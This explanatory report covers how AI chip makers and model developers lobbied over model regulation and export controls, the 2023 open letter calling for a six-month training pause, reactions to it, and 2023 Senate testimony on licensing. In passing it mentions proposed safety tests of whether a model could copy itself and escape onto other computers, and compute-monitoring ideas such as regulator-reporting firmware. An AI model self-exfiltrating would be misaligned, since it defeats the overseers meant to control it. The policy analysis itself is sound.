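# Industry lobbying on AI regulation and the calls for a pause: how chip makers and model developers came to want different laws

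## The companies, what they sell and how they influence law

Since 2022, companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) chips and companies that build AI models have lobbied governments over rules for AI models and over export controls, which limit where companies may sell the chips. Over the same period, open letters called for AI development to pause or slow, and some developers later did too. Most of the lobbying has taken place in the United States, where the largest companies of both kinds are based, and some in the European Union.

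Chip makers and model developers need each other, since models cannot run without chips and few people would buy an AI chip without models to run on it. But what each side gains or loses from a given law depends on who pays whom.

### Who sells what to whom

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers (the model's parameters) until the program predicts its training data well. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, takes many thousands of specialised processors. Inference, which is running the trained model to answer users' questions, also takes processors. The industry calls the computing power used for training and inference "compute".

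Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train models and mostly sell access to them, by subscription or by the amount of text processed. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the parameters so that anyone with enough chips can run them. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle rent out computing power. Chip makers design or manufacture the processors. Nvidia is by far the largest designer, and AMD is its main American competitor. Nvidia pays the Taiwanese company TSMC to make its chips, and TSMC buys machines from equipment makers such as ASML in the Netherlands, which are subject to their own export rules.

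Money flows mostly from users to developers, then to cloud providers, then to chip makers, and a great deal of it ends up with Nvidia. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Developers often contribute to Nvidia's revenue indirectly. In its report for the quarter to April, Nvidia (2026) estimated that a single unnamed "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers.

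Suppliers also invest in their customers. In its quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) said that by late July it held $99 billion of equity in other companies and had promised $25 billion more. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, put the growth in Nvidia's holdings at nearly twelvefold in a year. In August Nvidia also guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments on data centres in Ohio that OpenAI is to occupy. In exchange, the site will house only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. Cloud providers had started investing in model developers earlier. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) listed Microsoft among OpenAI's investors and Google's parent, Alphabet, among Anthropic's.

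Several companies belong to two or all three of these groups. Google trains the Gemini models, rents out compute and designs its own AI chips. Amazon also designs chips and trains models, but is still a very large customer of Nvidia. On an August 2026 call with investors, Nvidia (2026) announced that Amazon's cloud business would install another 2 million Nvidia processors and offer its customers Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models. Nvidia is therefore also a model developer, in a sense. It may also become the owner of the best-known library of open models, since Verdict relayed a report by The Information that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion.

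These commercial ties change quickly. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a partnership with OpenAI for at least 10 gigawatts of equipment. Two months later, Nvidia's quarterly results listed among the highlights both that deal and Anthropic's plan to run on Nvidia hardware for the first time. Anyone who explains a company's position by its commercial ties needs to know what those ties were when the company took that position.

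### What each kind of law requires

Rules on models apply to the developer, which may have to test a model for dangerous capabilities, publish a safety plan or report incidents. Under the strictest proposals, it needs a licence before training or releasing a model. Legislators often apply such rules only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 operations.

Export controls impose duties on the seller. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need a licence before a company may ship them to a given country. Some controls also apply to cloud providers that rent out access to chips from abroad.

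| Kind of company | What it sells | Effect of rules on models | Effect of export controls on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Access to models | Direct duties | Indirect: its own chip supply, and that of foreign rivals |
| Cloud provider | Rented compute | Direct duties if it also develops models | Direct duties if the rule covers remote access |
| Chip maker | Processors | Indirect: customers may buy less | Direct duties |

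A developer that neither ships nor rents out chips can support strict export controls and have almost nothing to comply with. Chip makers could likewise support strict rules on models without having to comply with them, but those rules might reduce their customers' orders. Nvidia warned investors of this in the July report, writing that restrictions on its ability to support other companies' models could materially harm its business.

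### How companies reach lawmakers

The oldest channel is registered lobbying. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company whose staff lobby the federal government above a fairly low threshold must register and report every quarter. Each report lists the company's total lobbying spending, its lobbyists, the bills and topics they worked on, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted.

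A report filed under the Lobbying Disclosure Act does not show which side the company took, so an entry for a chip export bill reads the same whether the company supported or opposed the bill. Companies also need not divide their total spending among bills, so a figure for Nvidia or OpenAI may combine lobbying on AI law with lobbying on taxes, immigration and energy. They need not name the officials they met. The Act counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time for a client or employer on lobbying, so a chief executive can lobby the president in person without being named in the report.

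Companies also lobby through trade associations. An association files its own lobbying report with one total, which does not show how much each member contributed. When members disagree, as a chip maker and its largest customers might, an association that represents both has to find a position they share or keep quiet.

The Act's definition of a lobbying contact excludes comments on proposed rules and testimony to committees, but both are usually public. Agencies generally invite written comments when they propose a rule, and companies respond at length, often with suggested wording. These documents are much better evidence of what a company wanted than the spending reports. They are still advocacy, and a company may ask for something quite different in private.

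Open letters cost little, and their influence depends on who signs them. Researchers and employees often sign as individuals, so their signatures do not commit their employers, and they sometimes sign letters that contradict their employer's position. Super PACs, a type of American political committee, cost far more. They may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but they may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. They report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but a donor can be a non-profit group that does not publish its own donors. Their advertisements need not mention AI. A legislator who has seen a colleague lose a seat to such a campaign may take that into account when voting on the next AI bill, even without hearing from a lobbyist.

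Research funding is even harder to see, because the Act does not require companies to report gifts to think tanks. The Brookings Institution, which published the Vipra and Korinek paper, chose to disclose in a note that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon support the institution. It also stated that no donation influenced the findings.

### Four ideas about interests and regulation

Economists have long studied why a company would ask for a law that binds it, and most accusations in the AI debate draw on their work, whether or not the accusers know it.

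In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. This idea is now called regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article. He started from the fact that the state can compel people and companies cannot. An industry with political influence could use it to get cash from the state, but cash attracts newcomers who then share it, so control over who may enter the industry is worth more. Stigler's example was American oil refiners, who preferred import quotas to a subsidy for this reason.

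Stigler's statistical test used the weight limits that every American state placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. He found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (trucks competed badly over long distances) and where the roads were better. The pattern fits a contest between farmers and railways. But the three factors together explained about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks, and one of them, road quality, is a good public reason for a weight limit. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, which seems right.

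The economist Sam Peltzman later proposed a milder version, in which a rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). American drug-safety rules are one example, because big companies can afford drug trials far more easily than small ones. This version suits AI better than the original. Vipra and Korinek found that frontier models are expensive to train but cheap to supply to each additional user, which already pushes the market towards a few producers. They named strategic lobbying and capture among the resulting risks.

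The second idea explains how a firm can profit from a rule that also costs it money. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared two ways to hurt a competitor. A firm that sells below cost loses money now in the hope of gains later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can gain at once, even if no rival leaves the market, and a mandatory product standard may do this at almost no cost to the firm that asked for it. They modelled one large firm and a fringe of small ones. If a rule raises the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) by c, and the large firm keeps its output the same, the market price rises by

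c ÷ (1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × r))

where s is the large firm's market share, e is how strongly buyers respond to price, and r is how strongly the small firms' supply responds to it. The large firm gains whenever this price rise exceeds the rise in its own average cost. Take a market share of 60%, with e = 1 and r = 2. A rule that adds $9 to the small firms' marginal cost then lifts the price by $4, and a large firm that pays $3 more per unit under the same rule still comes out ahead.

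Many of the costs that AI law imposes are fixed. A safety report costs much the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million do. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional literature dealt with costs that vary with output. A fixed cost harms small rivals by pushing them out of the market or deterring them from entering, rather than by raising the cost of each additional unit.

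The phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", often used in arguments about AI regulation, comes from Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle had reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, expecting to teach the regulators some economics, and was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them. He explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, which gives politicians a public reason to vote for them. Bootleggers support them too, because they sell more illegal liquor when the legal shops are shut. In AI, a campaigner who fears catastrophe may support the same bill as a developer whose competitors would struggle to comply with it. Similar alliances form against regulation, between people who distrust government on principle and companies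 that would save money. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude".

The last idea is about complements, products that people buy together. In *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky explains that when the price of a product falls, demand for its complements rises. Cheaper flights to Miami, for example, increase demand for hotel rooms there. A company therefore wants its complements to be as cheap and interchangeable as possible. Stigler had described the political side of this in 1971, when he wrote that butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

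AI models complement chips, so a chip maker gains when models are cheap, numerous and widely used, and it has little reason to care which developer wins. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, welcomed "more new foundation model makers" in the company's November 2025 results. A few months earlier, according to CIO Dive, he had credited open-source models with driving businesses around the world to adopt AI. (*Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Huang had resigned by the time of the November 2026 results.) In a July 2026 filing, Nvidia told investors that demand for open models promotes use of its products, but that demand for its chips could fall if those models ran mainly on competitors' hardware. A developer that sells access to a closed model sees a free open-weight model as a substitute for its own product.

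None of this establishes why a company took a position. A matching commercial interest is a reason to investigate further, but people can sincerely believe things that also profit them. Companies also misjudge their interests or serve them by accident. Spolsky used complements to explain why Netscape gave away its browser's source code. He then conceded that Netscape's managers probably did not know what they were doing and that its programmers had hit on a profitable strategy by accident. He also thought that Sun Microsystems, which sold hardware, had damaged itself when hostility to Microsoft led it to promote software that ran on anyone's hardware.

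Theories that explain a company's position by its commercial interests are also too flexible. They can attribute a large developer's support for a safety law to a wish to burden its rivals, and its opposition to a wish to save money, so they don't predict which position it will take. It helps to look at what a company did when a position became expensive, or whether it kept the position after its interests changed.

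### A worked example

Suppose a law on AI models requires testing and reports that cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% for one with $100 million, which could easily be more than its profit. The large developer might support the law because it thinks the law is wise, or because it can afford to comply and a competitor cannot, and its public statements would probably sound the same either way.

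If the law exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue, the small developer pays nothing, and the argument about rivals' costs is much weaker, at least until the small developer grows. Exemptions like this are common, which fits Stigler's observation that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received a quota equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%. Anyone accusing a developer of capture should first check which rivals the law exempts.

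Suppose a chip maker sells $100 billion of chips a year, 13% of them to one foreign country, and the government bans those sales. If other customers already have all the chips they want at the current price, the company loses up to $13 billion in revenue. If chips are scarce and domestic buyers are waiting for them, it can sell the banned country's share at home and lose almost nothing. If it resells half of that share, it loses $6.5 billion. A chip maker's objection to an export ban, and a domestic buyer's enthusiasm for it, therefore depend partly on whether there is a shortage, which chip buyers and sellers came to dispute in 2025.

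Customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, accounted for about 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2024, 19% in the next and 9% in the one after, according to the *Segment Information* in its accounts. Chips designed for one market may not sell in another, and in early 2025 Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on stock and purchase obligations for the H20, a chip it had designed for China. By the summer of 2026 the United States had licensed small sales of another chip, the H200, to Chinese customers, but China restricted the purchases and Nvidia shipped only a fraction of what the licences allowed. In its forecast for the following quarter, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre compute in China. When the buyer's own government blocks a sale, an American ban on it costs the seller very little that year, though it may cost more later if Chinese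 customers get used to Chinese chips.

### What a halt to the largest training runs would do

A halt and a reporting duty are both rules on models, but they distribute costs differently. For example, a government could stop all training runs above a compute threshold for six months and leave existing models on sale.

During a halt, frontier developers would stop spending on their next large models and keep the income from their current ones. The effect on each developer would depend on its place in the race. A halt would help a leader that expects to be overtaken, because it would delay the rival by half a year. All of them would have investors who had put in money expecting growth. Smaller developers would not be directly affected, because their training runs fall below the threshold, and they could use the time to catch up as far as the threshold allows. A halt would burden the largest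 firms most, unlike the $20 million compliance cost, which weighed most on the smallest. Developers in countries that did not join the halt could keep going and overtake everyone else.

Cloud providers would have chips set aside for training runs that were no longer legal. They could switch those chips to inference and lose little if customers were waiting for capacity. Otherwise the chips would sit idle while the providers kept paying for buildings and power. On the August 2026 call, Nvidia put the expected capital spending of the five biggest cloud companies at nearly $800 billion for the year.

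A short halt to training during a chip shortage would affect a chip maker much like the export ban in the example, since inference customers would buy the chips that training customers did not. The cost of a longer halt depends on what share of chips goes into large training runs, and Nvidia's published revenue categories do not separate training from inference. By July 2026 Nvidia had also committed $279 billion to suppliers for future production. It has invested in developers whose growth a halt would interrupt, and has partly guaranteed the rent of one of them, either OpenAI or a competitor. An analyst in Osmonbekov's article called the company "double exposed" if the boom slows. A leading developer could hope that a halt would preserve its lead, but it is hard to find anything in Nvidia's accounts that a halt would increase.

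## The March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a halt to training more powerful models. No developer stopped, and people still argue about a pause in much the same terms as they did that spring. The Institute also proposed rules that would have applied to chip makers and cloud providers as well as model developers.

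### The text of the letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. Under the proposal, companies could keep selling their existing models and making them safer and more reliable.

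During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing the result. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and it would be hard to meet with six months' work. OpenAI had recently written that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and that the most advanced of them might need to limit how fast their training compute grew. The signatories cited this as part of their case and argued that the time for both measures had come.

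The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4", and nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, but OpenAI had not disclosed that figure for GPT-4. The institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments published on 12 April, relied on an outside estimate that GPT-4 had taken about eight times as much compute as the next largest model. If that was right, a freeze at GPT-4's level would have stopped OpenAI at once while letting every other developer train models with much more compute than it had used before.

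The signatories also asked for lasting policies. They wanted governments to set up regulators for AI, require audits and certification, make companies liable for harm, fund safety research and prepare for economic disruption. They wanted developers to mark AI-generated content so that people could trace it. Most of these demands concern developers and governments, but the signatories also wanted regulators to track "large pools of computational capability". Those pools mostly belong to cloud providers, and the chip maker knows who bought the chips.

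The April brief proposed that governments make access to large amounts of specialised compute conditional on a risk assessment and monitor how data centres used it. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, would alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs. Cloud providers and high-volume suppliers of components would have to check who their customers were. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that American export controls, which dated from October 2022, required licences only for certain destinations, so officials could not use them to track chips accumulating inside the United States. Under its proposal, Nvidia would also have had regulatory duties on domestic sales and would have had to build some of the enforcement into its chips. Compute monitoring already had some support inside Anthropic, a model developer. For a detailed plan, the brief referred readers to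 a 2022 submission by a British think tank and several Anthropic employees.

### Who signed

The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when the press first reported it, and 27,565 by 5 May. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the total above 50,000 within two months, but the Future of Life Institute was still writing "more than 30,000" a year later. Some of the early signatures were false, because people had shared the letter on social media before its release and pranksters signed on behalf of others. The Future of Life Institute then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

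The prominent signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; the economist Daron Acemoglu; and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The executives who signed included Elon Musk, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which made image generators, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, a small AI lab. Three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, signed as individuals, and one of them had co-founded the Institute. The Institute's list of about 110 prominent signatories includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia or AMD.

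The Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI-focused non-profits. All the other signatories first saw it when they were asked to sign.

### How the companies replied

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded at an MIT event on 13 April that the letter lacked most of the "technical nuance" about where to pause. He also said that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. A month later he told the US Senate that the company had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

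By Altman's account, OpenAI was not going to train GPT-5 during the proposed six-month pause anyway. But OpenAI could change that plan, outsiders could not check it, and the letter covered any model stronger than GPT-4, not just GPT-5. A formal promise to pause would also have been risky for OpenAI unless Google made the same one. Google was preparing its Gemini models, which The Decoder expected to be Google's most powerful system to date.

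Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had not commented a week after the letter's date. A spokesperson for Anthropic told him it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to safety, but neither accepted nor rejected the proposal. Bill Gates, who had co-founded Microsoft but no longer ran it, doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything.

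In May, Altman did sign a different statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety. The 22-word statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed this one. The statement was much easier for a developer to support because it asked no company to do or stop doing anything.

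The letter called for a pause, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued in an interview for Goldman Sachs' *Nvidia CEO Huang urges faster AI development to make it safer* that companies should develop AI "as fast as possible" because "safety requires technology". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which had made ChatGPT more accurate and appropriate. This training method uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve later ones. Huang rejected a single regulator for all AI and expected existing agencies to regulate it product by product, with the road-safety regulator handling cars and the aviation regulator handling aircraft.

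Huang was right that safety methods come out of AI research. But the signatories had exempted research on existing models, so his argument is a better case for more safety work than for larger training runs, which require more of Nvidia's chips. In July 2026 he was still urging policymakers to ignore "science fiction" fears, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026).

Lisa Su, the head of AMD, also thought going slower was the wrong answer, and PC Gamer's *If you're worried about what AI will do* called her reply a little self-serving. She was more flexible about hardware. When asked in September 2023 whether she would accept government restrictions on AI chips, she replied that nobody could limit the chip alone but that AMD could build safeguards into the combination of chip and model. The Verge's *AMD is open to regulations on what AI chips can do* (2023) quoted her as "absolutely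 willing to be at that table", a much weaker commitment than accepting firmware that reports to a regulator.

### What signatories told two students

Struckman and Kupiec wanted to know whether the people who signed the letter agreed with it. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, along with nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. Of the 143 people they wrote to, 37 (26%) took part. They interviewed 21 of these, and the others filled in a form.

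Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. The group signed because they thought companies were moving too fast, and they hoped to get the attention of regulators and the public. Some also wanted to help the developers. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a firm that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors.

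None of them wanted to leave AI entirely to the market, but they disagreed about what to do. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not want OpenAI to stop its work, but he asked for ways to inspect training data and methods. James Koppel thought nobody should develop a system stronger than GPT-4, because even a 1% chance of human extinction was too high.

The study was a paper for an undergraduate course. The sample is small and leans towards MIT, three quarters of those approached did not take part, and everyone interviewed approved the way the paper presented them, so I would not draw percentages from it. But people rarely volunteer that they signed something they disagreed with, so the signatories who admitted this were probably telling the truth. It is therefore a mistake to count all of the letter's tens of thousands of signatures as support for a pause.

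### Did signatories want to slow a rival?

Elon Musk is the main reason people question the signatories' motives. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and was its largest early donor. He left its board in 2018 and later criticised its for-profit arm and Microsoft's investment in it. On 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date on the letter, he became a director of a new Nevada company called X.AI. The public learned of this only in mid-April, when the filing surfaced. By then Musk had also bought thousands of processors, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* (2023).

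A pause would have suited a new company like Musk's xAI. OpenAI would have had to stay at GPT-4's level while xAI hired researchers and trained its first models below that level. The pause would have restricted xAI only once it was ready to overtake GPT-4, which it could hardly have managed in six months.

Musk later sued OpenAI over its turn towards profit, and at the 2026 trial OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about the letter. Robertson wrote in a live report that Musk signed it shortly before he incorporated xAI, but the Nevada filing is older than the letter. OpenAI also argued that the lawsuit was meant to undercut its growth and help xAI, as Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reported. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late (KTVU's *Live updates*, 2026). The verdict tells us little about why he had signed the letter three years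 earlier, and OpenAI had good reason to present him as a jealous competitor.

In Musk's favour, he had been warning about dangerous AI for years before he had a company to protect. He did not stop building xAI, which looks bad, but someone who believes a pause works only if everyone joins has no reason to pause alone. Altman could have made the same argument. Since the proposal never required Musk to give anything up, his conduct does not show whether he supported it out of conviction or self-interest, and it may well have been both.

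A few other signatories had something to gain. Mostaque and Leahy ran AI companies that were behind OpenAI after the release of GPT-4. Craig Peters was chief executive of Getty Images, which sells photographs and so competes with image generators. But more than half of the prominent signatories were academics, several of them retired, and a pause would not have helped them sell anything. Some may have hoped for research money, since the letter asked governments to fund safety work, but governments could do that without stopping OpenAI. The DeepMind researchers signed a proposal that would have restricted their own employer. The charge of self-interest is plausible for Musk and perhaps a few other executives, but it does not explain why most of the others signed.

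### The arguments for and against a pause

The case for a pause starts from competition between developers, each of which may prefer to go slower but fears that the others will not. The Future of Life Institute believed that the labs would like a pause, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the competitive pressure. Governments also need longer to write rules than companies need to train models. Benjamin Rosman, one of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, said that programmers normally release a product, see what goes wrong and fix it, but that with very capable AI there might be only one chance to get something right.

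The Institute's favourite precedent was the Asilomar conference of 1975. Biologists had stopped certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and at Asilomar they agreed on rules for resuming them. That halt worked, but it came before there was much of a biotechnology industry, and the scientists did not have investors waiting for a product.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher whose company Landing AI helps businesses use computer vision, called the proposal "a terrible idea". He wrote on Twitter that nobody could implement a moratorium without government enforcement, and that governments would be acting anti-competitively and setting a bad precedent if they halted technologies they did not understand. He also listed beneficial uses of AI in education, health care and food, most of which could have continued under the letter's terms. Enforcement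 was a real gap, however, because the signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable but, as Kahn noted, did not explain how anyone would verify it.

The best way to enforce a pause would be to control chips. *Computing power and the governance of artificial intelligence* argues that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms, because regulators can detect it, measure it and deny it to people, and because very few companies produce the chips. A data centre with thousands of processors takes up a building and uses a great deal of electricity, whereas a stolen algorithm fits on a memory stick. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), one of whom worked for the campaign group PauseAI, developed this into a proposal for a global "Compute Pause Button". No such system existed in March 2023, and governments could not have built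 one in six months, so the only pause available was a voluntary one between companies that did not trust each other. More than three years later, Fortune (2026) was still reporting experts' view that no single company could credibly slow down on its own.

Other writers doubted the fixed period more than the idea of stopping. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop certain work whenever a model fails. Other developers would hear of the result and stop related work too, and all would resume only after reaching set safety thresholds. This ties the halt to evidence of danger but depends on good tests and honest reporting. Larsen (2023), in *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*, thought a pause would be useful only if governments used it to build rules that outlasted it. David Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, complained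 that there was little point in agreeing or disagreeing with a policy that had no details. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little and wanted an indefinite halt.

Many people worried that a pause would help rivals abroad, especially in China. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody would win by building a system they could not control. The first point was reasonable if GPT-4 was as far ahead as the Institute believed, but it applies only to a short pause. In the same document, the Institute conceded that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause long enough to put those measures in place might also let rivals catch up, unless they joined the pause or could not get the chips.

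Another objection concerns stored-up compute, sometimes called overhang. During a halt, chip makers keep producing and researchers keep finding better methods, so when the halt ends, developers can jump straight to a much larger model. If the compute in the largest training runs would otherwise grow fourfold a year, the first new run after a six-month halt could be twice the size of the last one. That is less than the eightfold gap between GPT-4 and its nearest competitor in the Institute's estimate. After a three-year halt, it could be 64 times the size. Developers would be no further ahead than if they had never stopped, but they would have skipped the models in between, from which they might have learned what goes wrong. The objection is therefore weak against the letter and much stronger against a long halt. It also depends on companies continuing to buy chips they may not use for training,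 and a government could limit how fast training runs grow afterwards, as OpenAI had suggested in its own statement.

The letter's sharpest critics also distrusted the AI companies. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had co-written a paper on the dangers of ever larger language models, which the letter cited in its first footnote. She wrote on Twitter that the harms were about the concentration of power, oppression, and damage to the natural world and to the supply of reliable information, and had never been about "too powerful" AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the letter fed the hype around AI, made existing harms harder to tackle and would probably benefit the companies it was supposed to restrain.

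The Institute answered in its FAQs that people could work on both kinds of harm, and listed present-day measures it had supported, including the European Union's AI Act. The interviews partly support this, since the signatories talked at length about misinformation, lost jobs and corporate power. But Bender and Narayanan were objecting to the letter's effect on public debate, and the signatories' private worries don't settle what that effect was. Companies may even be flattered to hear their products described as a possible threat to civilisation.

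### After six months and after a year

By late September 2023 the six months were over and developers were still "charging ahead", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop them, and blamed a "race to the bottom" between companies. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the model developer Inflection AI, accused the letter's writers of "virtue signaling" and thought they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

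The organisers had moved on to other demands. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) called on governments to register large accumulations of compute, audit powerful systems, and license a model's release only after its developer had proved it safe. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained in the same statement that there had been plenty of talk and no new laws. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, told Axios that a British government summit in November was now the best hope of slowing down. He wanted China to play a leading part in it, and cited China's approval process for chatbots as proof that governments could delay releases. He called the voluntary safety commitments that American companies had made at the White House "not nearly up to the task".

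On the letter's first anniversary, 22 March 2024, Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. He welcomed President Biden's order that developers share safety test results with the government, the declaration 28 countries signed at the British summit, and the European Parliament's passage of the AI Act. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to these actions, since the EU had been drafting its law well before March 2023 and the Future of Life Institute had an interest in claiming influence.

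Aguirre repeated the demands for audits, liability, regulators and public research money, and added cybersecurity standards to stop criminals and others from misusing the models. He did not repeat the demand for a six-month pause. He no longer expected the companies to restrain themselves, and wrote that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside". He complained that the largest companies admitted the risks but were still "aggressively lobbying against regulation". The open letters later in 2024 supported or opposed a safety bill in California and did not ask for a pause either. The next prominent call to stop came in October 2025.

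## 2022 and 2023: model developers ask for licensing, chip makers resist export limits

Two months after the pause letter, OpenAI's chief executive asked the US Senate to require licences for the most powerful AI models. Chip makers were arguing separately with the Commerce Department over which processors they could sell to China. Developers and chip makers seldom spoke about each other's issue, though chip makers discussed rules on models when a senator asked.

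### Altman's proposal

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would write. Sam Altman listed three, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. It would set safety standards, with tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results.

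Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models would need a license. Altman thought the easiest test would be the amount of compute used in training, with a threshold that could move up or down as algorithms improved. But he preferred a test based on what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He told another senator that the models of the day did not need a licensing agency. He wanted one for the models that might come as companies approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

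Altman's written testimony was softer than his spoken testimony. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he suggested "licensing or registration requirements" together with incentives to comply. The difference matters to companies because an agency can refuse a licence, while registration may only require a company to tell the government what it is doing.

Other companies disagreed about licences. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the same hearing that existing agencies could oversee AI and that Congress should regulate particular uses of it instead of the technology itself. Much of the burden would then have fallen on IBM's business customers. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, agreed with Altman. Its president, Brad Smith, told the subcommittee in September that a developer should need a licence before releasing an advanced model, just as a driver needs one before taking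 a car on the road, according to Miller's *Transcript* (2023). The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had included a licensing regime in their outline for a bill. Blumenthal hoped for a law by the end of the year, but Congress never passed one.

### Who would a licence keep out?

A licence controls who may enter an industry, a favour Stigler thought incumbents valued more than cash. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI start-ups, used Yandle's terms to accuse the heads of AI companies of being bootleggers who wanted the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation that autumn against the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Both men had interests at stake, since the start-ups Andreessen backed might have needed licences and Meta was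 giving away the weights of its Llama models.

Altman had tried to answer the charge in advance. He told Ossoff that the law should not hold back smaller companies, researchers or open-source models, and that only systems above the threshold should need a licence. A start-up training a model with a hundredth of GPT-4's compute would not have needed one. GeekWire (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

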